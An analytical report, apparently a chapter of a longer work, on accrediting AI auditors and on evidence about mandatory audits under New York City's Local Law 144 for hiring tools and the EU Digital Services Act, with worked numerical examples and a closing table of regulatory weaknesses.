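Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people in the field for *Going pro?* (2025), their report for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The interviewees included the heads of the audit groups ForHumanity, Eticas AI and BABL AI, an auditor from ORCAA, and the head of policy at METR, which evaluates advanced models.

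Nearly all of them saw benefits in some form of accreditation or certification. Several of their organisations train or certify auditors, which makes this support weaker evidence that accreditation improves audits. They disagreed about who should run a scheme, and many thought their own organisation was best placed to run it.

Their doubts are more informative, since some of them had an interest in keeping quiet. One person involved in certification said that some certificates "just look nice" while others show real ability, and that it is hard to tell them apart. A client who can't judge an auditor may not be able to judge the auditor's credentials either.

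Another interviewee thought that people with long experience didn't need a further certificate. Groves and colleagues point out that if experienced auditors don't get certified, the certificate may come to mark its holders as beginners, and clients could reasonably prefer auditors without one.

Certificates can also go out of date. An interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, an auditor certified to test chatbots would have to learn mostly new methods to test agents. A certificate could avoid this by testing only general knowledge, but then it would be weak evidence that the holder could audit any particular system. Groves and colleagues also worry that someone with a general certificate might feel qualified to assess a specialized system, such as a medical one, and wrongly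 declare it safe.

The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical skill, knowledge of the law and experience in managing risk. They thought one person was unlikely to be expert in all three, and preferred teams of specialists.

They also doubted that accreditation would make audits consistent while the standards remained vague. One auditor complained that a company could satisfy some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that you "could build a Walmart between the two". Two accredited auditors could follow the standard correctly and still demand very different things from the hiring tool's vendor.

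### When to accredit

An early accreditation scheme has to use whatever tests of auditors exist, even if they are crude. Suppose 100 firms sell AI audits and 60 are competent. The scheme accredits 80 per cent of the competent firms and 40 per cent of the others, or 48 competent firms and 16 incompetent ones. A hospital that picks an accredited firm at random has a 75 per cent chance of getting a competent one, up from 60 per cent without the scheme. But the scheme also turns away 12 competent firms, perhaps because they use newer methods than its assessors recognise.

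The improvement is worth having unless it leads buyers to stop doing their own checks, which a weak audit can also do. Many people already overestimate how closely AI tools are checked. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

Early accreditation schemes also tend to favour large firms, as registration fees do. An accounting firm that does 100 audits a year can recover a $100,000 cost by adding $1,000 to each bill, while a university group that does four would have to add $25,000. One interviewee in *Going pro?* thought that the four biggest accounting firms had almost the whole market for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act because its audit rules were so demanding. Those firms could then help write the next version of the rules.

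Delaying accreditation also has drawbacks, because companies already buy AI audits and California's registry of auditors will not test their competence. Each year without a check lets unqualified firms gain clients and influence, which makes them harder to remove later. Unsuitable methods can also become established even without accreditation, because many auditors use them.

Some people interviewed for *Going pro?* welcomed New York City's law on hiring tools as a step towards making audits normal, even though its bias test doesn't measure a tool's accuracy. Others feared that adopting poor standards, even briefly, would make audits symbolic and discredit the profession.

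### Ways to accredit early

A provisional scheme would let auditors start work under rules that could soon be changed. For example, accreditation could lapse after two years unless inspectors had read a sample of the firm's finished audits and repeated some of its tests. If inspectors removed half of the 16 incompetent firms in the example, a hospital's chance of picking a competent one would rise from 75 to about 86 per cent. The US Food and Drug Administration can already withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a food supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness.

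Provisional accreditation has two weaknesses. Buyers may overlook the word "provisional", and an authority may hesitate to let a large firm's accreditation lapse when many companies depend on it. A public list of the inspectors' findings would help with both.

Specialised accreditation deals better with the problem that no auditor is competent in everything. Brundage and colleagues would divide it into tiers by the depth of the audit. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for individuals, such as technical testing, risk management or law, and people could add tracks as their careers develop. An auditor of hiring tools could then qualify without learning about biological weapons. But with too many tracks, each would have few candidates and few people competent to examine them.

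It might also be easier to certify individual auditors before accrediting firms, as Britain plans to do. An individual certificate is cheaper, doesn't exclude small organisations, and stays with auditors when they change employers. Auditors who could lose their certificates for misconduct would have a personal reason to resist a manager who wanted a more lenient report.

Yet firms make many of the decisions that affect an audit's quality. They set the budget, negotiate with the client and decide who signs the report. A firm could employ ten certified auditors but give them only two days for a job that needs two weeks. The journalists and public-interest groups whom Raji and colleagues want to include could still qualify, as long as the scheme did not assume that every auditor works in a large firm. US financial auditing combines licences for individual accountants with inspections of their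 firms.

An authority could avoid much of the dilemma about timing by first accrediting auditors on their conduct, then adding requirements for particular tests once comparisons between auditors have shown which ones work. A state supervisor could already enforce rules of conduct on financial ties, test records and gaps in the evidence. These rules will probably not go out of date when the next kind of AI system appears, and a small organisation can afford to follow them.

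## Do required audits change what companies do?

A law can make companies commission audits, but even an accredited auditor with a good framework can't help job applicants if the company ignores the findings. The American state audit laws of 2026 are too new for anyone to measure their effects, but two older laws have been in force long enough to study. New York City's Local Law 144 covers bias in hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act covers the wider social risks of very large online platforms.

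### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, lists three conditions for using a covered tool. An auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates must receive certain notices.

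The auditor, who must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The ratios compare how often each group advances or, if the tool only scores candidates, how often each group scores above the median. The audit does not cover age or disability.

The law sets no pass mark. The hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.76 would comply as long as the employer published the figure. So would a tool with a ratio of 0.3, although the employer using it might be breaking federal discrimination law. The law relies on publicity. In theory, candidates use the results to decide where to apply, and employers worried about their reputations demand fairer software from vendors.

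New York City's bias audit law covers a hiring tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two hospitals could therefore use the same hiring software and only one of them need an audit. If the first gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, and the interview and references 30 per cent each, it needs an audit. If the second gives the score 30 per cent and the interview 40 per cent, it doesn't need one unless it lets the score overrule other conclusions.

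Each hospital decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the city's draft rules. Civil-society groups often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

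### The search for audit reports

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a determined job seeker could find the required audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for them from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

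The 95 per cent of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such software, may think its software is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law. Employers can also send the notice directly to applicants, and the students would not have seen those notices because they did not apply for jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

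One employer replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This is the clearest change of conduct in the study. It is hard to say whether the change helped applicants, because the law doesn't require employers to report how fairly their human reviewers choose among them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason not to publish a bad ratio, since an applicant or a federal agency could use it against them in court. The maximum fine for one violation, $1,500 a day, adds up to about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost more.

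Selective publication can make a market look much fairer than it is. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 40 of the audits find a ratio below 0.8. If 30 per cent of the employers with good results publish them, but only 5 per cent of those with bad results do, the public will see 18 good reports and two bad ones. Ninety per cent of the published reports will be favourable, compared with 60 per cent of all audits.

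### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, though over 98 per cent use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

Fifty-three per cent of these audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier study's result than it seems, because one audit contains many ratios. If each of 15 ratios had an independent 5 per cent chance of being low, about 54 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex.

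Many of the favourable ratios are also unreliable, because 83 per cent of the audits were missing data on the race or sex of some applicants. For example, if 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.90. But if another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 36 per cent (90/250) and the ratio 0.72. If all 50 were women who advanced, the ratio would be 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

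Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when an employer has too few records. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could hardly show how the tool treats anyone. Employers may also pool their records with those of other companies, so a reader often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it.

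The rules let auditors leave out ratios for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. This makes statistical sense for one small employer, but the group left out is usually Indigenous applicants, and an employer that gets few of them may never have to report how its software treats them.

One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. They also found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year a tool is in use.

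### What auditors experienced

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, most of them auditors, between July and December 2023 and found that auditors were improvising on all three.

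Auditors had difficulty getting data because the law binds employers, while vendors hold much of the data. Some vendors cited trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements kept other data from the auditors. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the information needed for the audit. The same auditor said that the guidance barely mentions how to sample records, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

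Auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is male. Some employers described audits as independent when another of their own departments had done them.

The interviewees also saw benefits. Some clients began to document their AI systems and discuss them more widely, and one auditor presented the law to clients as a "golden opportunity" to change their organisations. These reports are plausible, but they don't show that any applicant was treated more fairly. They also come from people who sell the services, two of whom said that advising clients on such changes was more lucrative than only helping with an audit.

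### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the system "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls did not reach the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

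The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence and the quality of the data. Nobody has proved these violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by borderline cases. The department had not followed its own review procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

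The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and to ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had flagged. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that produced a fifth of the audit reports Gerchick and colleagues collected and would gain from stricter enforcement.

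The department has since become more active. In a November 2026 alert, *Don't Try This in New York City*, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff than his predecessor. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026) describes the city as building a more concrete strategy on AI at work. But the extra staff will make little difference to hiring tools if the department still waits for complaints from applicants who don't know that software rejected them.

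### Yearly audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to claim exemption. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that about 10 per cent of the EU's population use each month. These companies must assess the risks of their own services, such as illegal content and harm to children, and pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. An auditor whose opinion isn't positive must recommend specific measures. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as their deadline for meeting the extra duties.

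The companies choose their auditors, and most chose large accounting firms. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). X used another firm and later replaced it.

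These auditors found fault with most of their clients. Gjorgjiev (2026), writing in a magazine linked to KPMG, reports that every 2024 audit report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the 2025 round, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports with the others.

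The conclusions on individual obligations were much more favourable. KPMG (2026) found that 79 per cent were positive in the second round, up from 72 per cent, and 15 per cent were positive with comments, down from 17 per cent. Negative conclusions fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The three shares total 100 per cent, so they leave out any obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. A platform can do well on most obligations and still get a negative opinion overall. If it had 40 obligations and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each, its chance of failing at least one would be about 92 per cent. KPMG also notes that Commission investigations constrained the overall opinions.

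The improvement may mean that companies complied better in the second year, that they had learned what auditors wanted to see, or that auditors became more lenient. The group of platforms also changed. KPMG audits some of these companies, so it has an interest in the explanation that they complied better.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied the first 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. These problems make the positive conclusions less convincing, at least on that subject.

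It is hard to tell whether the audits agree with the Commission's own findings. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that the Commission has fined X, AliExpress and Temu a total of €870 million. X and AliExpress both had negative conclusions in their first audits, but so did 16 other services, so a negative conclusion did little to predict a fine. A better test would check, for each obligation, whether the auditors had faulted the same conduct that the Commission later punished. The Commission doesn't have to wait for the audits. The EU's rules on them, reproduced by Lexaris, describe them as one of several sources of information for regulators.

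Pornhub did not change its age-verification policy even though its auditor, FTI Consulting, found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to verify all its visitors' ages, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument. Platforms were still publishing their reports for the 2026 round at the start of December.

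Official guidance seems to have had more effect on what companies examine. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their own procedures with them. Snapchat added two risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't establish whether users are safe.

### What publication adds

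Both regimes require companies to publish information about their audits, so outsiders can check the auditors. The Comptroller's staff could re-examine the 32 companies only because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already compiled lists of published audits. Scott and Jahangir's outlet has built a searchable library of the European reports. The studies by Wright, Gerchick and Zornetta would also have been impossible if companies had kept the audits private, as they do with most voluntary ones.

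However, the documents omit much of what readers need. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62 per cent of the New York audits, or the date when the employer first used the tool in 86 per cent, although the law requires that date. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address, erasing the old one. The first European risk assessments were long but mostly repeated what the platforms had already published, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

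Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Training data may contain personal information, and a model's design may be a trade secret. But a table of selection rates reveals very little about how software works. Companies also fear lawsuits, and legislators could reduce that fear by barring the use of published audits in court. Companies would probably then publish more audits, but applicants harmed by the tools would lose evidence. I think it would be better to require employers to file every audit with the city, which could publish them all in one place, so that employers could no longer publish only when the results were good.

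Even so, few job seekers would read the audit reports. Wright and colleagues' students looked through an average of 17 pages when searching for a notice and 19 when searching for an audit report, often without success. None of the reports they found explained its figures well enough for a job seeker to act on them.

A certification label would be easier to understand, but its effects are hard to predict, as a review by Wright and colleagues of studies on other labels and notices suggests. These disclosures help some people in some circumstances and can backfire. In one experiment, statements that an employer offered equal opportunities reduced applications from minority job seekers. In another, diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal information that exposed them to discrimination. A label on hiring software could do similar harm if it reassured applicants about a tool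 that had passed a poor audit. Designers of a label should test whether it helps people tell good systems from bad ones, as well as whether it makes them trust AI more.

### Which faults accreditation or a common standard could fix

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that badly designed assessments may overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It suggests that New York's law was too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. The evidence supports that explanation, but narrow scope is only one of four weaknesses.

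| Weakness | In New York | Under the Digital Services Act | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Employers decide whether the law covers them | Less serious, because the Commission designates companies | A definition based on what the tool does |
| Weak enforcement | The city waited for complaints and missed likely violations | Large fines, but Pornhub disregarded two adverse findings | Active inspection and deadlines for correcting faults |
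| Poor criteria | No pass mark, and few rules on missing or artificial data | Companies largely define their own risks | A common standard for evidence, and legal limits on outcomes |
| Poor auditors or poor access | No check of competence; vendors withhold data | Problems in verifying companies' data | Accreditation, inspection of finished audits and a right to data |

Accreditation would address part of the last row. An accreditation body could exclude firms that invent demographic data or call a client's own department independent. But it couldn't make a vendor hand over records or influence an employer that never hired an auditor.

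A common standard could specify how to sample records, when auditors may use test data and how they must report missing applicants. Fifty-four per cent of the New York audits had an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if auditors compare every group with the most successful one, as the rules require. Clearer instructions could fix that fairly easily. A standards body could also propose a minimum ratio, but choosing one is partly a moral decision, and only a legislature or regulator could make it binding.

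The order of reforms matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 employers each use an unfair tool. Twenty per cent accept that the law covers them, half of those commission an audit, half of the audits find the fault, and 40 per cent of the employers who learn of it correct it. Of the 1,000 tools, 20 improve. If accreditation and a better standard raised the share of audits that find the fault from 50 to 90 per cent, 36 tools would improve. If a broader legal definition instead led 80 per cent of the employers to accept that the law covers them, 80 tools would improve. With both reforms, 144 would improve.

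New York could broaden its definition without waiting for better auditors. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both hospitals in the earlier example would then need an audit, but the city would still have to make sure they acted on bad results. Required audits reduced pollution in Gujarat, where the regulator received the results and could penalise the worst plants. *Actionable Auditing* found that the companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products without any legal duty to do so, after researchers publicly identified a fault they could fix. Job applicants in New York usually have neither a regulator acting on the audit nor a campaign that names the employer.
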